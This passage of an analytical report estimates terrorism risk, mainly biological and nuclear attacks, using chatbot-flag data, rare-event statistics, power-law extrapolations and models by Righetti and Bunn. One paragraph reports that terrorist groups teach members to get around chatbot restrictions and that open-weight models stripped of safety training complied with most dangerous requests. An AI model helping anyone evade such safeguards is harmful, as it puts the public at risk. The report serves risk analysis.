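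### Early warning or noise

There is a reasonable case that flagged requests rise before attacks do, which would make them a leading indicator. The Tumbler Ridge attacker appeared in OpenAI's system months before the shooting, and many other plotters consulted chatbots while preparing. Current and former employees of the main AI companies have noticed a broader increase in questions about mass violence, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). If a fixed share of people who ask go on to act, more questions mean more attempts.

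This argument is weak because it assumes the share is fixed. In the false-alarm example, a hundredfold increase in plotters raises the total number of flags by only 9%, from about 100,100 to 109,000. A 10% increase in ordinary users would raise it slightly more, with no new plotters. The total also changes when a company adjusts its filter or a newspaper story prompts thousands of people to try the same question. Referrals to the police have a similar problem, because OpenAI's looser criteria should produce more of them even if its users behave as before.

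There could also be more plotters than flagged users. Boko Haram's trainers taught members to hide their online activity and get around the chatbots' restrictions. The terrorism expert Daniel Byman told the press that terrorist groups also switch between companies' chatbots, so one group may appear in several companies' records without any company seeing the whole plan. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, where no company sees the questions. Tech Against Terrorism tested two such models whose safety training had been removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of dangerous requests.

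On present evidence, a flag can be a useful warning about a particular person, especially for shootings and bombings, but the total number of flags is too noisy to give an attempt rate for biological attacks. The total shows only that more people are willing to ask about biological weapons than we would expect from the incident databases.

Data on what happened to flagged users could change this. The most useful study would follow up a random sample of them, since a sample of the most alarming cases would exaggerate the danger. Investigators would record how many had bought materials or worked on an attack for at least a month, and how many were students, writers or testers. A rise in flags would deserve attention if ten in every thousand users had made serious preparations, but if none of several thousand had, most flags would be false alarms. Companies could also start from known attackers,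 as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge, and check how many had used their chatbots and how many of those users the software had flagged. Enough cases would give a real detection rate to replace the invented 90%.

Such a study would mostly investigate innocent people. It could measure preparations already made but not what people would have done if left alone, because a ban or a visit from the police may stop someone who would otherwise have gone ahead.

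OpenAI sent 126,597 child safety reports to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. No general American law requires companies to report requests about weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would make developers of the most advanced models report safety incidents involving biological and chemical threats within seven days, according to CybersecAsia. Those reports could produce a count across companies, but researchers would still need to know how the cases ended to work out how many requests lead to an attempt.

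## Estimating a rate from few or no past events

Some of the most worrying attacks, such as causing an epidemic with an engineered virus, have not happened yet. Dividing zero attacks by the number of years on record gives an estimated rate of zero, whether the record covers one year or a thousand. Statisticians can make better use of a record with no attacks than this. Where small attacks are common, they can also try to extrapolate from those to large ones.

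### The rule of three

Write *r* for the yearly rate of whatever the analyst is counting, which might be attempts, detected plots or successful attacks. Under the Poisson model, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is exp(−*rn*), so the higher the rate, the more surprising the silence. To find an upper limit, the analyst asks which rate would have left only a 5% chance of such a quiet record:

exp(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

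If an event has not happened in *n* years, the 95% upper limit on its yearly rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 50 years without an event, the limit is 3/50, or 6% a year. A 90% limit uses 2.3 instead of 3, and a 99% limit uses 4.6.

The rule is common in medicine, where it gives an upper limit on the rate of side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. If none of 300 patients had a seizure, the limit is 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first appearance in the medical literature to 1975 and warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. It can also make attacks look more frequent than they are, because fifty years without a given type of attack gives an upper limit of 6% a year, however implausible the attack is. The limit is the highest rate that fits the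 record reasonably well, and the best estimate may be far lower.

### Adding a prior

To get a best estimate, the analyst needs a *prior*, a probability distribution describing what they believed about the rate before looking at the record. *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies* (Semkow, 2023) found no acceptable way to handle a count of zero without a prior.

The gamma distribution is a convenient choice. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its density is proportional to *r*^(*a*−1) × exp(−*br*), with a mean of *a*/*b*. The Poisson probability of seeing *k* events in *n* years is proportional to *r*^*k* × exp(−*nr*). Multiplying the two gives *r*^(*a*+*k*−1) × exp(−(*b*+*n*)*r*), which is another gamma distribution. The analyst therefore only has to add the events to *a* and the years to *b*:

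new mean = (*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *n*)

The prior acts like *b* years of imaginary observation in which *a* events occurred. Analysts who want the prior to have little influence often use the Jeffreys prior, which has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. After 50 years with no events, it gives a mean of 0.5/50, or 1% a year. One event in those years would have tripled the mean to 3%. The table compares the Jeffreys prior with three others.

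| Prior | Mean before | Mean after 50 quiet years | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) | None | 2% | 6% |
| Jeffreys (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0) | None | 1% | 3.8% |
| Pessimistic (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 5) | 10% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Optimistic (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 500) | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.35% |

Fifty years without an event are strong evidence against a rate of 10% a year, and they lower the pessimist's estimate to about 1%. They hardly change the estimate of the optimist, who expected no events in that time. The two estimates still differ tenfold, solely because the pessimist and the optimist started with different priors.

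*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using the upper limit as the estimate, to be cautious, can give misleading results when the number goes into a further calculation. If the rate really were 6% a year, the chance of at least one event in the next 50 years would be 95%, an odd conclusion from 50 years without one. Averaging over the whole distribution given by the Jeffreys prior puts the chance at 29%.

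Splitting the record into categories causes a similar problem. Suppose an analyst lists ten kinds of attack, none of which has happened in 50 years, and applies the Jeffreys prior to each. Each kind gets a mean rate of 1% a year, so the total is 10% a year. Treating all ten as one category would have given a total of 1%. An "uninformative" prior can have a large effect when there are no events to outweigh it, so an analyst with real information about the attacks should put it in the prior.

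### What silence can distinguish

Suppose two analysts disagree about how often someone will attempt an attack that would kill millions. The pessimist expects 2 attempts a year and the optimist expects 0.2. Both give each attempt a 0.5% chance of success, so the yearly risk is 1% for the pessimist and 0.1% for the optimist.

Thirty years without a success barely help to decide between the pessimist and the optimist. The chance of seeing no success in that time is exp(−0.3), or 74%, if the pessimist is right and exp(−0.03), or 97%, if the optimist is. The *likelihood ratio*, which is the first chance divided by the second, is 0.76. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the pessimist a 43% chance. It would take about 330 years without a success to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the optimist's favor.

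Looking for attempts is much quicker. If the authorities detect one attempt in five, the pessimist expects two detections in five years and the optimist expects 0.2. The table shows what different detection records would imply.

| Record | Chance if 2 attempts a year | Chance if 0.2 a year | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years, no success | 74% | 97% | 0.76 |
| 5 years, none detected (one in five detectable) | 14% | 82% | 0.17 |
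| 5 years, none detected (one in fifty detectable) | 82% | 98% | 0.84 |
| 5 years, two detected (one in five detectable) | 27% | 1.6% | 17 |

After five years without a detected attempt, an initially undecided person would give the pessimist only a 14% chance of being right. Two detected attempts would put that chance at 94%. Failed attempts are therefore more informative about the attempt rate than the absence of a catastrophe is, because they should be far more common.

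Failed attempts also help estimate the success probability, *s*. The rule of three works for attempts as well as years, so if all 30 known attempts failed, the upper limit for *s* is about 10%. That limit is too low if future attackers will have better tools than past ones.

These estimates depend on knowing the detection rate. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries: if 99% of a city's residents report that they had none, burglary there is at least rare, but the same report from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence of that. If the authorities detect a share *d* of attempts, the upper bound from the rule of three becomes 3/(*nd*). If they detect one attempt in five, 50 years without a detection are compatible with up to 0.3 attempts a year.

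The choice of years also affects the estimate. Binder's database contains no attack since 2011 with a biological agent other than a toxin. An analyst who applied the rule of three to the 13 years from 2012 to 2024 would be choosing that period because it had no such attacks. The period should start at a date chosen for some other reason, such as the first year of the database, and the calculation should include any attacks from then on.

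In *Rare Events* (2009), JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, proposed collecting more of this evidence for bioterrorism. The Department of Defense had asked the group whether anyone could anticipate catastrophic terrorism. JASON suggested compiling hoaxes, statements of intent, purchases of restricted materials and failed or small attacks, then testing whether they correlate with larger attacks. It also warned that terrorist groups may exaggerate or hide their abilities, so not every apparent attempt is real.

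### Records that only survivors can read

If an attack had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. Anyone looking back over human history sees no human extinction, whether the yearly risk was one in a hundred or one in a billion. On this view, the lack of past extinctions is no evidence of which risk was the real one. Philosophers call this an *observer selection effect*, and some call the resulting underestimate of risk the "anthropic shadow".

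The effect is much smaller for attacks that kill fewer people. Suppose each attack kills a share *f* of humanity, and weight each possible history by the share of people who survive it. The chance that a survivor has seen *n* years without an attack is then exp(−*rn*(1−*f*)), and the rule of three becomes 3/(*n*(1−*f*)). If an attack would kill 10 million of 8 billion people, the upper limit on the annual rate after 50 years without one is still 6%. If it would kill half of humanity, the limit is 12%. If it would kill everyone, *f* is 1 and there is no upper limit.

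Not everyone accepts the correction, even for extinction. A prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have wondered about it if he had died. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that the risk was low. The dispute matters little for attacks that would kill thousands or even millions, or for the count of failed attempts, which leave people alive to record them.

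### From small attacks to large ones

Seismologists estimate the risk of a great earthquake partly by counting small ones. JASON notes that in southern California, earthquakes one point higher on the Richter scale are about ten times rarer, and planners use such patterns when they write building codes. If terrorist attacks follow a similar pattern, an analyst can use thousands of small attacks to estimate the chance of a very large one.

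Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, found such a pattern in 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2006. Above about 12 deaths, the sizes of attacks followed a *power law*. Among attacks that kill at least *m* people, the share that kill at least *x* is:

(*x*/*m*)^−(α−1)

The exponent α was about 2.4, so attacks with at least 1,000 deaths are about 25 times rarer than attacks with at least 100, and those are about 25 times rarer than attacks with at least ten. Frequency falls much more slowly here than in a bell curve. The paper calculates that if the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average, nearly 60,000 of them would be as tall as the tallest man on record and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

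Counting injuries as well as deaths, the exponent was about 2.5 for explosives and 1.5 for chemical and biological weapons. A lower exponent means that large attacks are relatively more common, and below 2 the theoretical average size is infinite. But the figure of 1.5 comes from only 19 attacks, and the authors acknowledge that the casualty count for the largest was too high.

### The chance of another 9/11

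Clauset and Woodard (2013) used the pattern in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* to assess how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were. They counted only the 2,749 deaths in New York, a toll still more than five times that of the next largest attack in their data.

A simple version of the calculation starts with the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people between 1968 and 2007. If the power-law exponent α is 2.4, the chance that one of these attacks kills at least 2,749 people is (2,749/10)^−1.4, or about 0.00038. Multiplying by 994 gives 0.38 expected attacks of that size, which is a 32% chance of at least one under the Poisson formula.

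This treats the exponent as known exactly. To allow for uncertainty about it, Clauset and Woodard used a technique called the bootstrap:

1. Remove 9/11 from the data, so that it does not influence the estimate of its own probability.
2. Draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the remaining attacks, so that some attacks appear several times and others not at all.
3. Find the death toll above which a power law fits the new dataset best, and estimate the exponent from the attacks above it.
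4. Calculate the chance that at least one attack in this upper tail kills 2,749 people or more.
5. Repeat the process 10,000 times. The average is the estimate, and the spread of the results gives a 90% confidence interval.

Clauset and Woodard estimated a 35% chance of an attack on the scale of 9/11 over the 40 years, with an interval from 18% to 67%. Fixing the threshold at ten deaths gave 30%. They also tried two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, in which very large attacks are somewhat rarer. These gave 19% and 11%, and they could not tell from the data which of the three curves was right. They concluded that the chance had been between 11% and 35%, so 9/11 was not a statistical outlier.

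JASON had earlier estimated the figure at 23% for 1968–2006, using a single power law for all deadly attacks. Clauset and Woodard repeated that calculation with corrected inputs and got 18%. They thought this was too low, because a power law that starts at one death implies that 4% of deadly attacks kill ten or more people, when the true share was 7.5%. The choice of database made a larger difference. With the Global Terrorism Database, their full method gave 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%.

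They forecast the chance of at least one attack of this size from 2012 to 2021, under three assumptions about how often terrorists would carry out deadly attacks.

| Deadly attacks per year | Log-normal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

Moving down a column changes the forecast more than moving along a row. JASON's own forecast for the decade after its report was only about 7%, largely because it assumed about 240 deadly attacks a year. The forecast depends heavily on the number of attacks, even with a detailed model of severity.

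One decade is also a weak test of such forecasts. With 2,000 attacks a year, the chance of a decade without another 9/11 is 54% under the power law and 81% under the log-normal. A quiet decade would therefore be only slight evidence for the log-normal, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.67 for the power law relative to the log-normal.

### Objections to the extrapolation

The journal printed six responses under the title *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Reich and Porter (2013) refitted the data with the generalised Pareto distribution, a more flexible family of curves that includes the power law. Using all attacks with more than ten deaths, they put the chance of a 9/11-sized attack at 9%. The estimate fell to 1% with a threshold of 50 deaths and to practically zero with a threshold of 100. They doubted that the 853 attacks above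 the lowest threshold were comparable to 9/11. They drew an analogy with rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms are a poor guide to extreme rainfall because it mostly comes from tropical storms.

Mohler (2013) found a similar problem with explosives, the weapon that contributed most to Clauset and Woodard's estimate. The power law fitted the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings poorly. Allowing a different slope above 80 deaths cut the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized bombing from 37% to about 4%.

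The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) generated artificial data with a known true probability, then ran Clauset and Woodard's procedure on it 1,000 times in each of six set-ups. In four set-ups, the 90% intervals contained the true probability about as often as they should. In the other two, they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time.

Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2013) answered that flexible curves can overfit, or follow accidents in the data, especially when a high threshold leaves few attacks. This is a fair reply to Reich and Porter, who had only 33 attacks with more than 100 deaths. Clauset and Woodard also preferred the power law because it was the only one of these curves for which researchers had published an explanation. This argument is less persuasive, since they conceded that nobody knew which of the explanations, if any, was correct.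 There are too few data to rule out either side's curve, so the range of 11% to 35% should extend lower.

### Waves and clusters

The forecasts also assume a steady rate of terrorist attacks, but the rate has varied. In Clauset and Woodard's data, the number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Gill (2013) saw signs of two or more distinct eras in the data. Home-grown terrorism in western Europe declined after groups such as the Provisional IRA and Baader-Meinhof disappeared, while Chechen terrorism emerged after the Soviet Union collapsed.

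White (2013) used assassinations of American presidents to illustrate the danger of extrapolating from few or no past events. A forecaster in 1864 would have seen no assassinations and predicted none for the next 40 years, but there were three by 1901. A forecaster in 1902, extrapolating from those three, would have predicted about five in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

Quiet years are weaker evidence of a low average rate if attacks come in waves. Suppose a type of attack happens once every 50 years on average. At a steady rate, the chance of 50 years without an attack is 37%. If half of all 50-year periods have no risk and the other half have twice the average rate, the chance rises to 57%. A quiet period may also end when conditions change.

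Attacks also cluster over weeks and months, either because one group is running a campaign or because others imitate it. *Self-exciting* models, which are also used for earthquake aftershocks, represent this by letting each attack raise the rate for a while:

rate at time *t* = μ + Σ *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

Here μ is a constant background rate, the sum runs over all earlier attacks at times *t*ᵢ, and *g* is a boost that fades over time. If each attack directly triggers *c* others on average, and *c* is below 1, the long-run rate is μ/(1 − *c*). With a background rate of two attacks a year and *c* at 0.5, the long-run rate is four attacks a year, half of them triggered by earlier ones. White lists applications to airline hijackings, the insurgency in Iraq, and terrorism in Southeast Asia and Colombia.

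Clustering makes a record less informative than its length suggests. When *c* is 0.5, the variance of the number of attacks over a long period is four times what the Poisson model predicts, so a record of 40 attacks gives an estimate of the average rate only about as precise as ten independent attacks would. If no earlier attack is still having an effect, a quiet period shows only that no background attack occurred, because there was nothing to trigger the others. By the rule of three, fifty quiet years therefore put an upper limit of 6% a year on the background rate, but with *c* at 0.5 the limit on the long-run rate is 12%.

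Models with a changing rate can still produce useful forecasts when there are many past attacks to fit them to, but they can't be fitted to a kind of attack that has never happened. Mohler fitted one to attacks worldwide that killed ten or more people between 1980 and 2011, and predicted 1,000 to 3,000 more such attacks from 2012 to 2021. That forecast made Clauset and Woodard's middle scenario, which implies about 1,650, more plausible than their other two.

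### Weapons with no record

Clauset and Woodard's method assumes that one process produces both small and large attacks. Schoenberg (2013) found it remarkable that a simple curve fits so well even though analysts disagree about what counts as terrorism and where one attack ends and the next begins. But a good fit to recorded attacks does not show that the curve continues to larger ones. When Clauset and Woodard fitted each weapon separately, they estimated a 0.9% chance that a knife attack would kill at least 2,749 people during the 40 years. Mohler asked whether an attack with knives or guns could cause 10,000 or 100,000 casualties, which a power law does not rule out. If no such attack could, the curve for those weapons must end below those numbers.

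The problem is worse for larger catastrophes. Extending the simple calculation to an attack that kills a million people gives a chance of about one in 10,000 over 40 years. The data behind that estimate are almost entirely bombings and shootings, which could hardly kill a million people in one attack, so they provide no information about the chance of an attack with a contagious engineered virus, which might. JASON made the same objection about nuclear weapons, noting that a kind of attack can be too rare to have appeared in the data and still be more likely than the curve implies. The extrapolation could therefore be much too high or much too low, and more data on bombings would not show which.

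## Estimating attempts from the number of capable and willing people

For an attack that has never happened, an analyst can start from the number of people who might attempt it. If 100,000 people could carry it out and one in a million of them would try in a given year, the analyst should expect about one attempt every ten years. Education statistics give a fair idea of how many people have the skills, but it is much harder to estimate how many of them would use those skills to kill thousands of strangers.

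Righetti's model of bioterrorism is the most explicit estimate of this kind. It covers lone attackers who make a virus to cause an epidemic. "Lone attackers" means one to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state, and "epidemic" means more than 10,000 deaths within three years. The model excludes larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, so its result covers only part of the risk from biological terrorism.

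### The six factors

The model multiplies six numbers:

people × laboratory success × operational success × willingness × escalation × deaths

To estimate the number of people, Righetti started with the relevant biology doctorates that American universities award, about 2,600 a year. Righetti counted the equivalent of 16 years of graduates instead of a full 45-year working life, because earlier classes were smaller and some of their skills are out of date. Multiplying by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world, gives about 87,000. After comparing this figure with private estimates, Righetti settled on 150,000, with a 90% interval from 40,000 to 400,000. Similar steps gave 20 million people with science or engineering degrees and 200 million others.

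Laboratory success is the share of each group who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody tried to stop them. The evidence on this share conflicts. Twelve experts in an earlier study gave highly skilled people a 55–75% chance and novices 0–5%. Righetti's survey implied 11% for the biologists and 1% for the graduates, while error rates from other technical work suggested about 13% and 0.02% for the same two groups. Righetti chose 20% for the biologists, 1% for the graduates and 0.05% for everyone else, allowing for the many people who would give up within a few months.

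Operational success is the share of those people who would also manage everything else, including obtaining materials, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. If this takes four difficult steps and each has a 30% chance of failure, 24% of people complete all four. Righetti compared this with other secretive projects. Two of 32 plots against American presidents injured the target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. The model uses 65% for the biologists and 26% for the other two groups. Some of Righetti's tables label these figures as the share who would be caught or stopped, but in the discussion they are the share who succeed, and Righetti expects the biologists to do better.

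Escalation is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic. Righetti gave a 40% chance that any known virus design could do so, a 50% chance that the attacker would pick the right one, and an 80% chance that it would then spread. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounded up to 20%. Righetti used the history of natural pandemics to estimate an average of 2.5 million deaths, with an interval from 100,000 to 10 million.

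The table multiplies the central estimates by hand. The *capable pool* is the number of people who could complete the attack if they tried.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | 220 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% | |
| Capable pool | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 | 97,500 |
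| Willingness, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | |
| Chance of an attack in a year | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% | 0.77% |
| Chance of an epidemic in a year | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.005% | 0.15% |

The total matches Righetti's headline figure of 0.15% a year. The 90% interval, from 0.02% to 1.4%, comes from a simulation that drew a value for each factor from its range and multiplied the values together, 100,000 times. Willingness contributes more to the width of this interval than any other factor in the table. Its interval for the biologists runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100, while the interval for the number of biologists spans a factor of ten.

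Some of the intermediate figures differ from Righetti's. The simulation gave a yearly chance of attack of 0.35% for the biologists, not 0.59%, and 1% for all three groups together. Righetti seems to report medians, and multiplying or adding the medians of skewed distributions doesn't generally give the median of the result. Similarly, multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives about 3,800 expected deaths a year, while Righetti reports 2,000. A log-normal distribution with Righetti's interval for deaths has a mean of about 2.7 million but a median of 1 million, so a median result would be lower.

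### Comparison classes for willingness

Nobody has measured the willingness rate, which Righetti calls the radicalization rate. Righetti therefore compared epidemic terrorism with events that might be about as rare, and judged whether it would be rarer or more common than each. The table converts the results to a common unit.

| Comparison class | Rate per million people per year | How Righetti reads it |
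|---|---|---|
| Individuals seeking biological agents other than toxins | 0.01 | Near the true rate |
| Past cases that might have involved a pandemic agent if biology had allowed it | 0.002 | Too low |
| Plots to assassinate American presidents | 0.0025 in the appendix, 0.1 in the main text | Near the true rate |
| Murder-suicides by commercial pilots | 0.3 | At least ten times too high |
| Mass shootings in the United States | 0.08 for all, 0.015 for those in public | At least ten times too high |
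| Serial killers in the United States | 0.3 at the 1980s peak, 0.05 recently | Too high |
| People with extreme beliefs who act on them | 0.0005 | Too low |

Most of these estimates divide the number of cases by the number of people and the number of years. START's database of CBRN cases has 13 individuals who sought biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024. At least half of those whose education is known had a degree, so Righetti took half of the 13, or 6.5 cases, and divided by 21 million people and 30 years, which gives 0.01 cases per million people per year. For pilots, six attempted murder-suicides among about 333,000 people over 54 years give 0.3 per million per year.

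To estimate attempts from beliefs, Righetti first used the sizes of online communities to guess that 0.05% to 0.5% of American adults hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmentalist beliefs that could justify an epidemic. Perhaps 2% to 8% of them would support violence, or up to four times as many if people with such extreme views are also more violent. Data on jihadists, the far right and environmental activists suggest that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 supporters of violence act on it in a given year. Righetti then assumed that 10% to 50% of those who act would try to start a pandemic. The median result is one attempt every ten years in the United States. The estimate leaves out anyone who acts without an ideology, such as a scientist with a grudge.

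Two of the figures in Righetti's main text look too high. The text gives 32 plots against presidents per 400 million person-years (one person-year is one person for one year), or about 0.1 per million. But 175 million adults over nearly 80 years make about 14 billion person-years. The appendix gives one plot per 400 million person-years, which seems correct. The main text also treats past CBRN cases as equivalent to two attempts by graduates in 30 years and divides by 200 million person-years, for a rate of 0.01 per million. But 20 million graduates over 30 years make 600 million person-years, so the rate should be 0.003 per million.

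These slips matter because the chosen rate for graduates, 0.03 per million, is about halfway between 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. The same midpoint for the corrected figures is about 0.003. The appendix ends with a best guess of one in a billion, or 0.001 per million, which is 30 times lower than the model's rate. Righetti does not explain the difference.

The rate of 0.03 is also twice the rate of public mass shootings in the United States, although Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than mass shootings. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the shooting figures count completed attacks and the model counts anyone who works on a virus for a month. Still, 0.03 is plausible only if the public record misses most attempts, and Righetti suspects that it misses many. Lone attackers may also be more willing than groups to kill indiscriminately,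 since they have fewer allies to protect. Some members of online communities have openly welcomed the idea of a disease that reduces the population.

Righetti chose a rate ten times higher for biologists, 0.3 per million. Biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible, and someone with a good chance of success is more likely to think it worth trying. The specialists and forecasters in Righetti's survey also thought biologists were far more likely to try than other people.

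None of the comparison classes measures this rate directly, but the anthrax letters of 2001 allow a rough check, which Righetti does not make. If Bruce Ivins was the only scientist among 150,000 to attempt a biological attack in 30 years, the rate is about 0.2 per million per year. Under the Poisson model, a single case is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 1 per million. Ivins is also an imperfect precedent, because his suspected motive, winning support for anthrax vaccine research, would have given him little reason to start an epidemic.

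Pilots are perhaps the better comparison for biologists, because pilots' work also gives them the means to kill many people. The rate of 0.3 per million implies that a biologist is about as likely to try to start an epidemic in a given year as a commercial pilot is to crash an aircraft deliberately. That seems high for biologists, because crashing an aircraft takes a pilot minutes and requires no new skills.

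For people without science degrees, Righetti chose a rate of 0.01 per million, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.3. This choice has little effect on the final risk because so few of these people could succeed. Dividing the rate for graduates by ten lowers the yearly chance of an epidemic only modestly, from 0.15% to about 0.125%. Dividing the biologists' rate by ten lowers the chance to less than 0.05%, and dividing all three rates by ten lowers it to 0.015%.

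### How many attempts the rates imply

Righetti applies the willingness rates only to people who could succeed, but the comparison classes behind those rates mostly count everyone in a population, including people who would fail. Righetti does not work out how many attempts the rates would imply if they held for everyone, though the calculation is simple.

| Group | Attempts per year | Share of attempts | Share of successful releases |
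|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.045 | 2% | 76% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 0.6 | 23% | 20% |
| Others | 2.0 | 76% | 3% |
| Total | 2.6 | | |

On these figures, someone in the world starts a serious attempt to make an epidemic virus every four or five months, and only about one attempt in 350 ends in a successful release. There would have been about 85 attempts from 1993 to 2024, but START's database has 13 individuals who sought any biological agent other than a toxin, and some of them probably did not want an epidemic or never spent a month working towards one. Several experts told Righetti that attempts at epidemic terrorism were plausible as "once-in-a-generation" events, which is close to the rate for the biologists alone.

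Missing records could explain much of the gap. The database would need to contain about one attempt in seven, a much smaller undercount than the thirtyfold one that some experts suspect for ricin. Short attempts are the most likely to go unrecorded. Righetti estimates that 16% of people who spend a month on an attack would continue for six months, so about 14 of the 85 attempts would have lasted that long. If only attempts of that length become public, the model fits the record almost exactly, though this may well be a coincidence.

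The populations have also grown, so today's numbers overstate how many attempts we should have expected in the 1990s. This explains only a little, because the 200 million people without science degrees account for three-quarters of the total, and their number has grown more slowly than the number of graduates.

The rate for that group is the figure most likely to be wrong. If about half of the 13 recorded individuals had no degree, the implied rate among 200 million people is 0.001 per million, a tenth of the rate in the model. Using 0.001 would cut the implied total from 2.6 attempts a year to 0.8, or about 27 over the whole period, and the database would then contain about half of those attempts. The yearly chance of an epidemic would hardly change, because the people removed from the count had almost no chance of success.

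Alternatively, the rates may be right for capable people but too high for everyone else. A graduate who could make a virus may be more tempted to try than one who could not. If so, the rates do not apply to whole populations.

The absence of any epidemic attack so far does not help to choose between these explanations, because even with 85 attempts the model predicts only 0.25 successful releases in 32 years and a 78% chance of none. Better evidence about failed attempts would help. If police and intelligence agencies worldwide knew of only a handful of attempts in three decades, and had good reason to think they had detected most attempts, the rates for the two larger groups would be too high.

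### Counting groups instead of people

A lone graduate is very unlikely to build a nuclear bomb, so models of nuclear terrorism usually count organisations. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) starts with the number of groups that want a nuclear weapon and have some chance of getting one. Bunn's example has two such groups, each with a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or the material for one, which gives a rate of 0.6 attempts a year.

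Other analysts often skip this step and set the probability of an attack to one in their risk calculations, as Nelson and Nelson (2011) point out in *Probability of Attempted Armed Theft of Nuclear Weapons*. That is adequate for comparing two ways of defending the same site, but not for dividing a budget between sites that may not be equally attractive to attackers.

Bunn's groups can acquire a weapon or material in four ways:

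| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20% chance of acquisition. Bunn then gave the group a 40% chance of turning what it had acquired into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. Each attempt therefore has a 5.6% chance of success (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7). With 0.6 attempts a year, the risk of a nuclear attack is 3.4% a year and 29% over a decade.

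Bunn presented these numbers as one plausible set, not a forecast, but did compare the attempt rate with the three to six known attempts in the previous 15 years. Divided between two groups, those attempts give a 10–20% chance per group per year. Bunn used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. With the known attempts alone, the risk over a decade would be between 11% and 21%, so a good part of the result comes from the allowance for undetected attempts.

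If one of Bunn's two groups breaks up, the attempt rate halves, whereas arresting one person hardly affects a population of 20 million. The number of groups can also be zero, as Bunn thought it probably was until the late 1980s. An attempt rate estimated from past groups may therefore be a poor guide once those groups are gone.

Mueller (2008), in *The Atomic Terrorist*, came to a very different conclusion from a similar chain of steps, arguing that the barriers together make a terrorist nuclear bomb extremely unlikely. According to Kwok, Mueller drew on work by the analyst Michael Levi that divides the task into 20 steps, all of which must succeed. The result depends almost entirely on how hard each step is:

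| Chance of passing each step | Chance of passing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 87% | 6% |
| 50% | 1 in a million |
| 33% | 1 in 3.5 billion |

Bunn's 5.6% is equivalent to about an 87% chance of passing each of the 20 steps. Someone who thinks 50% is more realistic will conclude that the risk is tens of thousands of times lower, even if they accept Bunn's number of attempts. Mueller disputes that number too. According to a Belfer Center reply, he claims that people have greatly exaggerated the nuclear intentions of groups such as al-Qaeda. But if each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the risk is negligible whether there are 0.6 or six attempts a year.

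Multiplying 20 separate probabilities probably makes the risk look too low, because a group that gets through the early steps is likely to be more capable than average and may be able to repeat a failed step or find a way around it. However, Bunn's figures could easily be too high. Bunn found no confirmed theft of nuclear material that terrorists had instigated, although six attempts that each had a 20% chance of acquiring something would all fail about a quarter of the time.

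Bunn's numbers imply about a 50% chance of going 20 years without a nuclear terrorist attack, while Mueller's view implies a chance of practically 100%. The absence of an attack since 2006 is therefore evidence for Mueller's view, but only by a factor of two, which is too little to settle the matter.

### When skill and intent go together

To estimate how many capable people will attempt an attack, it is tempting to multiply the number of capable people by the average willingness of the population. This works only if skilled people are neither more nor less willing than others. Write *N* for the number of people, *c* for a person's chance of being capable, and *w* for the chance that the person tries in a given year. Then:

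expected attempts by capable people = *N* × (average *c* × average *w* + covariance of *c* and *w*)

Multiplying the averages leaves out the covariance, which is positive if more skilled people tend to be more willing, negative if they tend to be less willing, and zero if skill and willingness are unrelated.

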